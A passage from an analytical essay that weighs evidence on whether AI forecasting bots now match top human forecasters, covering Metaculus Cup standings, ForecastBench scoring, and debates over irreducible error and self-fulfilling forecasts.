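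The trading profits are less decisive than they sound. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the stake about 57,000 times, which is hard to attribute to chance if the account is accurate. But a trader only needs to find markets where the price is wrong, and can ignore the rest. On 1,610 questions from an active prediction market, Bridgewater's system was slightly less accurate than the market price, yet combining its forecasts with the price gave better results than the price alone. Such a system might make money without being the better forecaster overall. We also hear mostly from the founders whose bots won.

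Alexander had similar reservations. An AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, while a person might spend several hours finding one and several more analysing it. Alexander asked whether Preseen's founder could multiply the money by as much again and was told no, because the AI had already taken the easy profits and similar bots were starting to compete for the rest. Alexander's best guess was that bots were very slightly ahead in finance and humans very slightly ahead in everything else. FutureSearch's chief, Dan Schwarz, also distinguished forecasting skill from trading profit in an interview summarized in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

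Alexander's larger claim in the essay was that bots should be well beyond the best humans by mid-2027 if they keep improving at the same rate. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will spread through society like earlier technologies and won't suddenly surpass us at everything. They had predicted that AI would never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is "irreducible" and humans are already close to the limit. Alexander disagreed but called it a great test case. If AI stopped improving at the level of the best humans, Kapoor and Narayanan might also be right about other skills, such as persuasion.

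### Daniel Reeves and irreducible error

Some uncertainty remains however clever the forecaster is. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out beforehand, an event has a probability *q*, and you forecast *p*. Your expected Brier score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

You can reduce the first part to zero by forecasting the true probability. The second part is the irreducible error. In a football game where the better team has a 60% chance of winning, the irreducible error is 0.24. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25, so even the best possible forecaster can improve on that by only 0.01. When the true chance is 95%, the irreducible error is less than 0.05, so a good forecaster can gain far more.

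Daniel Reeves thinks most of what we want to predict resembles the football game. In July 2026, AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* compared such prediction to forecasting next month's weather. Reeves had co-written a 2010 study of football, baseball and Hollywood box office takings, which found that prediction markets were barely more accurate than polls or very simple statistical models. He therefore thought Alexander was too ready to extend the trend line, and expected AI to become only slightly better than the best humans.

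Reeves also complained that Alexander had conceded too much to Kapoor and Narayanan by treating forecasting as a test of AI in general. Candy Land, a children's board game, involves no skill, so an AI's failure to beat people at it would reveal nothing about the AI. If forecasting is mostly luck beyond a certain point, an AI's failure to improve past that point would be equally uninformative. Reeves expects AI eventually to become "wildly superhuman at most things, just not forecasting in particular".

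Alexander answered in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August. The 2010 study had found that markets' error was only 3% lower than that of simple models for sports and 6% lower for films, but those models already included the most useful facts. In football, adding the teams' records to a model that considered only home advantage had improved its performance by 0.8 percentage points. The market improved it by another 0.4 points, half as much as the teams' records had.

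Sport is also unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. By Alexander's figures, informed forecasts of sport beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier scale, while the Pros on Metaculus beat it by 0.13. Reeves and colleagues had anticipated the point about evenly matched teams and repeated their analysis using only games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The market's advantage was still small. Alexander wasn't convinced, because forecasters do so much better on world events.

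The figures show that politics is more predictable than football, but not how much forecasts could still improve. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so the Pros score about 0.12. They have almost no room to improve if the irreducible error on those questions is 0.11, but a lot if it is 0.05, and nobody knows which is closer.

Alexander tried to estimate the limit by analogy. One calculation supposed that the best AI would surpass top forecasters by as much as Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, surpasses ordinary professionals. Another used chess, where the best programs can now give a grandmaster a head start of more than two pawns. For an event that a prediction market put at 50% and that then happened, Alexander estimated that the best possible AIs would on average have said between 54% and 62%. Alexander acknowledged that these calculations are rough and that AI helped with some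 of them, so they are mainly useful for indicating scale. Alexander thought there was about a 70% chance that AI would go far beyond the best humans.

### Why Robert de Neufville changed sides

The idea that humans are near the limit assumes that they already use most of the relevant information. On August 22, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen and so has an interest in the matter, gave a reason to doubt this. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that top human forecasters still outdid the strongest language models on politics and society. In de Neufville's view, the models didn't seem good at producing new insights and lacked the unspoken sense of how things tend to go that people get from living in the world.

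Many in the field had similar doubts. Warren Hatch, the chief executive of Good Judgment, told *The Guardian* in 2025 that AI would excel at forecasting figures such as monthly inflation, but that people would stay ahead where there was little data and the answer depended on judgment.

De Neufville now thinks that judgment matters less than it seemed to, because people often rely on it when proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates and detailed evidence. Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results published as PDFs in Amharic for one Cup question, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another. Few human entrants would do that much research for a share of $5,000.

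This account fits the BRICS example, where the bot's advantage came from finding Brazil's position early. It also suggests that some of the error we call irreducible remains only because nobody had time to reduce it. How much is still unclear, and de Neufville offers examples rather than measurements. De Neufville also describes the Cup as closer to an exhibition match than to a strict test of bots against people.

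By August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville still saw many flaws in them. They can't read some web pages that people can, which should be fairly easy to fix. They also misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much and miss connections that another forecaster would make. These reasoning faults will take longer to correct, but human forecasters have them too.

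## The September 2026 result and The Economist's reading of it

A bot reportedly won the summer 2026 edition. *The Economist* ran an article about AI and the Cup on September 16 and, according to second-hand accounts, presented the result as AI overtaking humans in another domain of intelligence. This description relies on those accounts, not the article's text, so what follows evaluates the idea itself rather than the magazine's argument for it.

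Others have read the result in much the same way. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance at traditional forecasting questions", and linked to *The Economist*'s article as support on the Cup. A leaderboard can establish only that a bot came first, but it's easy to go from that to saying that bots forecast as well as the best people, and then to saying that AI has surpassed human judgment.

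### The standings in August

No final table of the summer Cup has been found. The latest available standings are from August 20, when the tournament was still running, and de Neufville published them on August 22.

| Place on August 20 | Entrant | Bot or person | Points | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 | – |
| 2 | benshindel | Person | 620.6 | 40.0 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Person | 587.6 | 73.0 |
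| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 | 103.9 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 | 127.6 |

You can't work out the winner from this. Suppose two events were still undecided, and laertes had put 65% on each while benshindel had put 80% on each. If both entrants had held those forecasts throughout and both events had happened, benshindel would have gained 100 × ln(0.8/0.65), or about 21 points, on laertes for each question and taken the lead.

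The bot that reportedly won may therefore be laertes or another bot. The final margin, the number of entrants and the exact number of questions are unknown. The calculations below assume 55 questions, the middle of the Cup's usual range.

### How much a 40-point lead is worth

Even an excellent forecaster sometimes gives 30% to something that happens, so peer scores jump around from question to question. As an illustration, suppose that a forecaster's score has a standard deviation of 30 points, meaning that it typically lands about that far above or below the forecaster's average. Suppose also that the questions are independent, so that luck on one has nothing to do with luck on another. Good and bad luck then partly cancel out, and the spread of the total grows only with the square root of the number of questions:

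30 × √55 ≈ 222

A forecaster with an expected score of 600 points would score between about 380 and 820 in two tournaments out of three. The gap between laertes and benshindel was 40 points.

The figure of 30 is an assumption, but it doesn't seem too high. In the spring 2026 bots-only tournament, Metaculus found that the ten best bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points a question, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. If those are 95% intervals and the bots answered nearly all of the 297 questions, their scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 37. The Cup averages each forecast over time, which probably makes the scores vary a little less. But several Cup questions may depend on the same war or election, and a forecaster who misreads it can lose points on all of them. Metaculus gives overlapping questions less weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't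 remove it.

Chance alone could produce a lead as large as laertes's, which was about 40 points. About fifty entrants forecast on most of the questions in a Cup. If fifty equally good forecasters answered every question and their luck were independent, the winner would beat the runner-up by about 90 points on average. Strong forecasters tend to gain and lose on the same questions, though, which keeps their totals closer together. With a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, the average lead would be about 40 points.

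More Cups wouldn't settle a contest this close. A lead of forty points over 55 questions is about 0.7 points a question. Even with the correlation of 0.8, it would take about 2,700 questions for an average lead of that size to reach twice its standard deviation, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance. At three Cups a year, that would take more than sixteen years, and no developer leaves a bot unchanged for that long.

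### The pattern across editions

The bots' record over several editions is better evidence than any one win. Mantic's bot came eighth in summer 2025 and fourth in the fall. It was in the top ten again in spring 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, and fifth on August 20.

If fifty equally good regulars competed for the top ten places, each would have a one-in-five chance. Excluding the summer of 2025, because that result drew attention to Mantic, leaves the three editions since. An average regular would make the top ten in all three about once in 125 attempts. Mantic's bot is almost certainly better than the average regular.

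Laertes has a shorter record. It, Mantic's bot and two people, benshindel and MarcosO, were in the top ten both in the spring and when Alexander checked the summer standings in July. If fifty regular entrants were equally skilled, about two of the spring's top ten would return by luck, and four or more would return about one time in ten. The four repeats therefore suggest, but don't prove, lasting skill among both the bots and the people.

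Bots have done well in other contests too. By July, Preseen's bot had come first in Market Pulse, a Metaculus finance tournament, ahead of every human entrant, including MarcosO. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi, presumably the developer of the fourth-place bot, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on one of the two kinds of question in ForecastBench.

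Five bots in the Cup's top ten are nevertheless weaker evidence than five unrelated successes would be, because many bots use the same underlying models. Metaculus surveyed developers after the spring bots-only tournament. The ten highest-placed developers who replied had all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later model in the same series for their final forecasts, and nine had used GPT-5.4. When a popular model disagrees with most people about, say, whether a ceasefire will hold, the bots using it will rise or fall in the table together. A season with five bots in the top ten could easily be followed by one with two, even if neither the bots nor the people had changed.

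### What the totals hide

Unanswered questions score zero, so a good forecaster could lose 40 points by missing a few. The leader scored 661 points over 55 questions, or about 12 a question. At that rate, a forecaster who took a week's holiday and missed about four new questions would lose more than 40 points.

A person who averages 13 points on 48 questions is more accurate than a bot that averages 12 on all 55, but would finish with 624 points to the bot's 660. The August totals don't include how many questions each entrant answered or how long each forecast stood, so nobody can tell from them whether something like this happened to benshindel.

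The same advantage may explain some of the bots' other good results. A program that always answers promptly will keep finishing near the top, so Mantic's repeated high finishes are good evidence of a lasting advantage but not necessarily of better judgment. Market Pulse also requires bots to keep updating their forecasts while a question is open, according to Metaculus.

The Cup doesn't show that AI has caught up with humans in a kind of thinking, because it doesn't compare answers that both gave to the same questions at the same time.

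### Are bots as good as the best people?

A bot's victory is less surprising when more of the serious contenders are bots. In August, bots held five of the top ten places. If those ten entrants had been equally likely to win, there would have been a 50% chance of a bot coming first.

One win by a bot makes it more likely that bots are ahead of the best people, but it doesn't rule out that people are ahead. As an illustration, suppose a bot would win 30% of Cups if the best people were slightly ahead, 50% if the two sides were level and 70% if the bots were slightly ahead. For someone who began by thinking these three situations equally likely, a bot's win should raise the probability that bots are ahead from 33% to 47%, lower the probability that people are ahead from 33% to 20%, and leave the probability that they are level at 33%. The fall edition, which ends on January 1, 2027, will provide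 about as much evidence.

It is also unclear whether the best forecasters took part. In August, Metaculus publicized a remark by Veniamin Veselovsky, in connection with an episode of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, that some of the world's best forecasters were competing in "this World Cup of Forecasting". Alexander has used the same comparison. But national football teams have to qualify for the World Cup, and few that qualify would decline to play. Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, and strong forecasters have little financial reason to spend four months competing for a share of $5,000. Some could probably earn more by betting on prediction markets.

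The bots' developers chose to enter as well, for different reasons. They can't win the prize money, but a high place is good publicity for a company that sells forecasts. Such a company can spend far more on research for each question than a person hoping to win a few hundred dollars. The bots' forecasts are no less accurate for this, but the Cup compares well-funded systems with people who mostly forecast in their spare time, so a bot could come first without being better than the best people would be if someone paid them to try.

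Even so, the Cup's results now reasonably suggest that bots and the best human forecasters are roughly equal, though they can't show which side is slightly ahead. Bots from different developers have been near the top for a year, and the best people haven't had a clear lead in any recent edition.

### Has AI surpassed human judgment?

If forecasting has fallen to AI, it hasn't fallen in the way chess did. The best chess players no longer have a realistic chance in a match against the best programs, whereas people were second and third in the Cup on August 20.

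The human entrants may have had help from AI, too. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. In de Neufville's view, AI has proved useful as a tool, but it is still uncertain how far forecasting bots need human supervision. Such help complicates any contest between people and AI, because the leaderboard doesn't show how much each contributed to a result. Entrants who used AI may owe some of a win to the software, and may have added little of value themselves if they still lost to a bot.

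The Cup also tests only part of what we normally mean by judgment. Entrants answer somebody else's questions, which come with a deadline and rules for settling the answer. A government minister or company director usually has to work out which questions matter before anyone can put a probability on them. Alexander claims equal or better performance for AI only on "traditional" questions, and leaves open how well it does on other kinds.

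Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. As quoted on Astral Codex Ten, they had in mind "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". A bot that beats individual people in the Cup, by a margin that luck could easily explain, hasn't refuted that. A contest against a team of professionals is a better test. In summer 2026 the Pros finished 0.26 points a question ahead of a team of ten bots, by Wilson's calculation, a lead far too small to rule out chance.

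## Tim Harford's reading of the scores

Harford's column appeared in the *Financial Times* on September 16, 2026, the same day as *The Economist*'s article, and on his website on October 15. He relies on ForecastBench, where superforecasters score 68.9 out of 100, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and ordinary language models just over 61.

Harford isn't impressed that ordinary models have almost caught up with ordinary people, since both are "much closer to the dart-throwing primates than to forecasting perfection". He is impressed that specialised AI now seems indistinguishable from superforecasters. The remark about primates depends on how you measure distance, and the comparison with superforecasters uses forecasts that people made in July 2024.

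### How ForecastBench works

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date. If researchers test it on past events, it may already have read what happened. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by asking only about future events.

Every two weeks the system issues 500 yes-or-no questions. A program writes half of them, the dataset questions, by filling in templates with data from public databases. One in September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a coming 30-day period than its recent average. Another asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. The other half, the market questions, come from the prediction platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether a human would step on Mars by 2030.

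Dataset questions have up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away, but most of the later ones haven't passed yet. Each forecaster gives one probability per deadline and can't revise it, so ForecastBench, unlike the Cup, doesn't reward constant updating. The overall score gives equal weight to dataset and market questions.

For each dataset question, forecasters see a recent value of the statistic, and for each market question they usually see the platform's forecast from about ten days before the deadline. On a prediction market, that forecast is the price, since a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 36 cents implies a 36% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute keeps a Tournament leaderboard, where developers may use search tools and any other aids, and a Baseline leaderboard for models that get no tools or market prices.

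All the human scores come from one round in July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public, who each spent an hour on 20 questions from a set of 200. They also recruited 39 superforecasters, who each had nine days for 20 questions and could answer more. Each question received about 49 forecasts from the public and eight from superforecasters, and the institute scored the median of each group.

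The score of 68.9 is for this median forecast, although Harford attributes it to "the typical superforecaster". A typical superforecaster working alone would probably score lower. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced its October 2025 results, a commenter objected that comparing one language model with a crowd was unfair to the model. The objection applies less to the leading specialised systems, because many of them also combine several forecasts.

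The comparison between ordinary people and ordinary models is uneven too. Harford's figure of just over 61 probably comes from the Baseline leaderboard, where models don't see market prices, while the people in the 2024 round did see them. The models' small deficit therefore doesn't show that they forecast worse than the public. On the Tournament leaderboard, where models could see the prices, the public's median forecast had dropped to 22nd by October 2025.

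### What a score of 68.9 means

The institute adopted its current scale in March 2026. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define what they call the Brier Index as

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The square root undoes the squaring in the Brier score, and the subtraction makes higher scores better. A perfect forecaster gets 100, someone who always answers 50% gets 50, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 0.

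You can run the formula backwards to recover the Brier scores. The superforecasters' 68.9 corresponds to (1 − 0.689)², or about 0.097, and the public's 62.8 to about 0.138. (These are approximations, because the overall index averages the results for dataset and market questions.)

Harford explains the score of 68.9 by imagining a forecaster who gives some events a 68.9% chance each, all of which happen, and others a 31.1% chance each, none of which happen. The arithmetic is right, and Kučinskas and colleagues use the same kind of example. But this forecaster would be very odd, because they always know which way things will go and never become more confident.

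A more realistic forecaster with almost the same score says either 89% or 11% every time and is perfectly calibrated. The likelier outcome happens 89% of the time, which leaves a gap of 0.11, and fails to happen 11% of the time, which leaves a gap of 0.89. The average Brier score is

0.89 × 0.11² + 0.11 × 0.89² ≈ 0.098

which gives an index of 68.7. This forecaster picks the likelier outcome correctly almost nine times out of ten. It would be easy to see 68.9 in a newspaper and assume that superforecasters are right 68.9% of the time, but Kučinskas and colleagues warn that the index isn't a percentage of correct answers.

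Kučinskas and colleagues also corrected a mistake of their own on March 5, after a reader pointed it out. They had written that the index, like the Brier score, rewards forecasters for reporting exactly what they believe. On a single question, however, the index is just the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and that rule rewarded exaggeration in the earlier example of the die. The institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, and it told the reader that the mistake doesn't affect the ranking.

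### How close is everyone to the chimpanzee?

Harford's remark about dart-throwing primates is true on the index, where the public's score of 62.8 is closer to the chimp's 50 than to a perfect 100. On the Brier scale, the public's 0.138 is close to 0.125, the midpoint between always forecasting 50% and perfection. The table converts all four of Harford's figures.

| Forecaster | Index | Brier score | Calibrated forecaster with the same score always says | Share of the way from chance to perfection, by index | Share of the way, by Brier score |
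|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 | 89% or 11% | 38% | 61% |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.097 | 89% or 11% | 38% | 61% |
| Public | 62.8 | 0.138 | 83% or 17% | 26% | 45% |
| Ordinary language models | 61 | 0.152 | 81% or 19% | 22% | 39% |

Any forecaster with an index between 64.6 and 75, superforecasters included, is closer to the chimp than to perfection on the index but closer to perfection on the Brier scale. Measured by the calibrated forecaster in the fourth column, even the public is two-thirds of the way from 50% to certainty.

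All of these scales are valid, but the Brier score has a practical meaning that the index lacks. Suppose many people are deciding whether to insure against an event. Their premiums are spread evenly from nothing to the full value of the loss, and each person buys insurance if a forecaster's probability makes it look worthwhile. Some will pay for insurance they didn't need, and others will go without when they needed it. The total cost of these mistakes is proportional to the forecaster's Brier score. Following the public's forecasts instead of a constant forecast of 50% would eliminate about 45% of this cost, which is far from perfect but much better than guessing at random.

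The choice of scale also affected the institute's forecast of when AI would catch up. Early in 2026, a straight-line projection of the best models' Brier scores had them reaching the superforecasters' level in March 2027, while the same results on the index gave a date of May 2027.

A forecaster's distance from perfection also depends on how hard the questions are. The superforecasters' index was 70.6 in March and 68.9 in September, even though their forecasts dated from 2024 and hadn't changed. Dominus (2026) analysed the market questions independently in *The Copier Line* and traced a similar fall to how the institute calculates the index. The institute adjusts every forecaster's score to the average difficulty of all the questions resolved so far. Harder questions resolved between April and August, so everyone's index fell. A forecaster's index can therefore move closer to the chimp's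 without their forecasting getting any worse.

Nobody could reach 100, because some error is unavoidable. It is better to compare the scores with what you could achieve with little effort. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested several AI systems on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. It also scored a simple rule that used no language model, but copied the market price on market questions and used historical frequencies on dataset questions.

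The rule had an index of 69.9, while a leading system from the company Cassi had 70.8, a difference that could be luck. Only Murphy's own system, with 73.3, was clearly better than the rule. You can't compare these figures directly with Harford's, because the questions were different. But they suggest that much of an index around 70 comes from prices and historical frequencies that anyone can look up.

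### Comparing 2024 with 2026

Harford's main reservation is that today's AI systems aren't answering the same questions that superforecasters answered, and that some questions are far easier than others. For example, it is easier to predict whether Scotland will declare independence by next month than whether Vladimir Putin will still be president of Russia at the end of 2030. Murphy found that question difficulty explained 62% of the variation in scores.

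The institute tries to remove this effect by estimating the difficulty of each question:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − difficulty of the questions answered + average difficulty of all questions

On the Tournament leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, so a question counts as hard if the price was badly wrong. By August 2026, 57 of the market questions from the human round had resolved. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' Brier score on them was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The difference, −0.0173, means the superforecasters did better than the market. Adding the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, gives 0.0596, which is an index of 75.6.

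This assumes that beating the market by 0.0173 is equally hard in 2024 and 2026, which may not be true. Prediction markets have grown from a hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry, and if that has made their prices more accurate, AI systems now have a harder standard to beat than the superforecasters had. The mix of prices also matters, because it's easier to improve on a price of 50% than on one of 98%. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from an unusual mix, and found that correcting for it would improve their adjusted score slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

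Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the forecasts. Its statistical model treats each score as the sum of two parts, one for the forecaster's skill and one for the question's difficulty. The model can separate the two only because some forecasters answer the same questions.

Suppose superforecasters beat Model A by 0.03 on the Brier scale in 2024. Model B beats Model A by 0.02 on questions from 2025, and Model C beats Model B by 0.01 on questions from 2026. Adding up the differences puts Model C level with the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same question. The institute said in October 2025 that it had compared GPT-4.5 with superforecasters entirely through intermediate models like these.

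Every link adds some error. If each of the three differences were uncertain by 0.005 and the errors were independent, the total would be uncertain by about 0.009, or roughly 1.4 points on the index. The gap in Harford's column is only 0.1 points. The calculation also assumes that Model B's advantage over Model A would be the same on any set of questions. If Model A is unusually bad at forecasting wars and the 2025 questions include many wars, the calculation will overrate Model B and every later model compared with it.

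Another problem is that old models' knowledge goes out of date. A model that learned nothing after early 2024 will probably do worse on questions about 2026, and its poor scores would make those questions look harder than they are, giving newer models too much credit for answering them. The institute therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after its training data ends. This reduces the bias, but the comparison then needs more links as time passes. The institute calls the comparison an extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time", a warning Harford quotes.

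### The institute's case for parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Its evidence was that Cassi's system, which topped the AI rankings, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

The institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the system would trail by at least this much about 41% of the time by chance. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's systems and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when the p-value is below 0.05.

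A test may find no significant difference between two forecasters because it is too imprecise to detect one, so that result doesn't show they are equal. The results for xAI and Google DeepMind are consistent with their systems matching the superforecasters or being somewhat worse. The case that Cassi matched the superforecasters is stronger because the measured gap was so small.

The institute paid particular attention to market questions, on which Cassi's system had overtaken the superforecasters. Dominus dates this to June 29, and by August the system's index on these questions was 76.6 to the superforecasters' 75.6. AI had already matched the superforecasters in May on dataset questions, where being able to look up a lot of data is a big advantage. Market questions more often concern one-off events that require judgment.

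The human round had only 57 resolved market questions, so a one-point lead means very little. Dominus calculated a 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' margin over the market. Converted to the index, that interval gives a plausible range of about 72.6 to 79.6 around their score of 75.6. Cassi's system was tested on far more questions, but that doesn't make the human score any more precise.

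AI's improvement is easier to establish than its lead. Between April and August, the leading AI went from roughly matching the latest market price to apparently beating it. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI scored 75.8. A forecaster able to submit the market price from the day forecasts were due would have scored about 76.3, slightly more than that AI. In August the same strategy would have scored 72.3, and Cassi's system scored over four points more.

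More AI systems are also doing well. On a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in July. The institute says its rankings at this stage are usually stable, but three of the four Google DeepMind models that were above the superforecasters in March had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. Even if several of the 17 drop back, it would be surprising if all of them did.

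The institute described its results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. That is a reasonable interpretation of the July figures if parity means being in the same range as a panel of superforecasters from 2024. The 0.1-point gap in Harford's column is far too small to show which is better.

### Good Judgment's objections

The company Good Judgment replied on July 24 with *Not So Fast*, which called the institute's announcement "clickbait". Tetlock co-founded Good Judgment and, according to Harford's column, is also the institute's president.

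Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and companies, so it could lose business if customers believe a program is just as accurate. It also owns the trademarks "Superforecaster" and "Superforecasting" and is building its own AI forecasting tools. Its criticisms may still be right, and readers can check several of them against the published data.

One criticism is that the superforecasters worked, in Good Judgment's words, "largely alone, with minimal updating", whereas its paid forecasters work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. This is only partly accurate, because about halfway through the nine days Karger and colleagues moved the superforecasters into a group stage, where they could read each other's reasoning and discuss every question. They couldn't update their forecasts after the deadline, but neither could the AI systems.

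Good Judgment has a stronger argument about the number of forecasters. It normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, twice the average in the 2024 round, and combines their forecasts with more sophisticated methods than a median, so its full service might have scored higher. Hauenstein and colleagues' reanalysis of the Good Judgment Project leaves some doubt about how much teamwork itself would add.

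The company also objects that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. An AI can answer these largely from sports databases and climate records, without much of the political judgment that the institute hoped market questions would test. Developers also now know the templates for the dataset questions and can adjust their systems to suit them. The superforecasters had no such opportunity in 2024.

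### Are the AI systems copying the market?

Good Judgment's most serious criticism is that AI systems may simply be repeating the market prices they see. The institute had found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. On 26 of 122 questions, the model's forecast matched the market price exactly. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't mention this.

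Prices make a large difference. Dominus compared the institute's baseline models with and without them. Without prices, the models had a median index of 51.5 on market questions, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With prices, they reached 68.1. They would have scored about 70.9 if they had submitted the price unchanged, so their own reasoning made the forecasts worse.

Most other entrants made the same mistake. Dominus examined 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price the forecasters had seen. After allowing for entrants who would beat the market by luck, Dominus couldn't show that any of them was more accurate than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

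Copying alone doesn't explain Cassi's result. Its system scored 5.7 points more than it would have by submitting the price it saw, and it also beat the more recent price from the day of the deadline. Considered on its own, a lead this large over the market would be unlikely by chance. Dominus thinks it is fair to consider the lead on its own because the institute had singled out Cassi's system before the analysis began. But the institute chose the system because it topped the same leaderboard, so luck could have helped it get there. This problem doesn't affect the superforecasters, who were part of the comparison from the beginning.

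The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some used them. One explained a forecast by writing that the current price of 36% was "about right". Both sides were therefore trying to improve on the same kind of information, and the best AI seems to have done so about as well as the people.

Good Judgment contrasts this with a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Harford also mentions the test and notes that AI did no better or worse than the market. Good Judgment adds that the AI's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based sources, and that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, for example, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s.

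The superforecasters did only slightly better in that example. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was 0.006, compared with a perfect 0 for the superforecasters. The Fed makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, and the test went back no further than November 2024, so it covers too few decisions for us to learn much about forecasting in general.

### A contest on the same questions

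Some superforecasters had doubts about the benchmark before AI caught up. In a survey the institute published in February, the superforecasters' median estimate was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028. AI experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent who expected an AI to beat the score by chance, given enough attempts. With hundreds of entries, the best one has probably been somewhat lucky, but the general rise in AI scores is harder to explain by luck.

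Having both sides answer the same questions avoids the difficulty adjustment. Alur and colleagues did this by running Bridgewater's system on two rounds of ForecastBench questions that had already resolved. According to Metaculus, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, and the superforecasters' median had 0.111. The result agrees with the institute's comparison, but the system was searching the web after the events had happened. The researchers tried to block pages that gave away the outcome, and found that about 1.65% of the search results still contained later information. Even a few leaks might be enough to produce a lead of 0.003.

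In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch invites the leading AI companies to a contest in which people and AI would start at the same time, with the same questions and access to the same information. No company had accepted when Hatch wrote. The institute has promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would make the human scores current again. Good Judgment expects little from that round if the format stays the same, and would rather have decision-makers choose the questions and let both sides update their forecasts until the answers are known.

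## Tim Harford's question: should we let AI forecast for us?

Even if a fair contest showed that AI forecasts as well as the best people, Harford would still have two reasons to hesitate before letting it forecast for us. The first is that forecasts can change what happens, and very large companies control the systems that would make them. The second is that people gain something from working out a forecast for themselves. More accurate AI wouldn't remove either concern, and it might make the first one worse, because people are more likely to act on a forecast they trust.

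### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Harford adds that forecasters often want their forecasts to change what people do. He quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote *Prophecy* (2026) and argues that you can be certain where someone will be tomorrow only if you "make them be there".

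Véliz is describing deliberate steering, in which the forecaster can bring about the predicted outcome. For example, a streaming service that predicts you will watch a certain series next can put that series at the top of your screen.

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because of how people react to it, whether or not the forecaster intends it. A bank might have a 5% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm, but a 99% chance if a trusted AI system publishes an alarming forecast and they rush to withdraw their money. The system could publish either 5% or 99% and be correct. By the formula for irreducible error, *q*(1 − *q*), the expected Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, for the 5% forecast and 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.010, for the 99% forecast. Lower scores are better, so the system can expect a better score for the forecast that makes the bank far more likely to fail.

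The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the event. You therefore can't tell from a good record whether a system foresaw events or helped to cause them. Today's Cup entrants have too few readers to start a bank run by predicting one, but a system that millions of people consult might.

Some forecasts are self-defeating. Suppose hospitals have an 80% chance of running out of beds in an epidemic if people carry on as normal, and a 20% chance if they stay at home. People stay at home only when the official forecast is above 50%. Publishing a forecast of 80% then lowers the true chance to 20%, while publishing 20% leaves it at 80%, so no published forecast can be right. The 80% warning would have an expected Brier score of 0.52, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, even though it reduced the risk by getting people to stay at home.

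### Véliz on prediction and power

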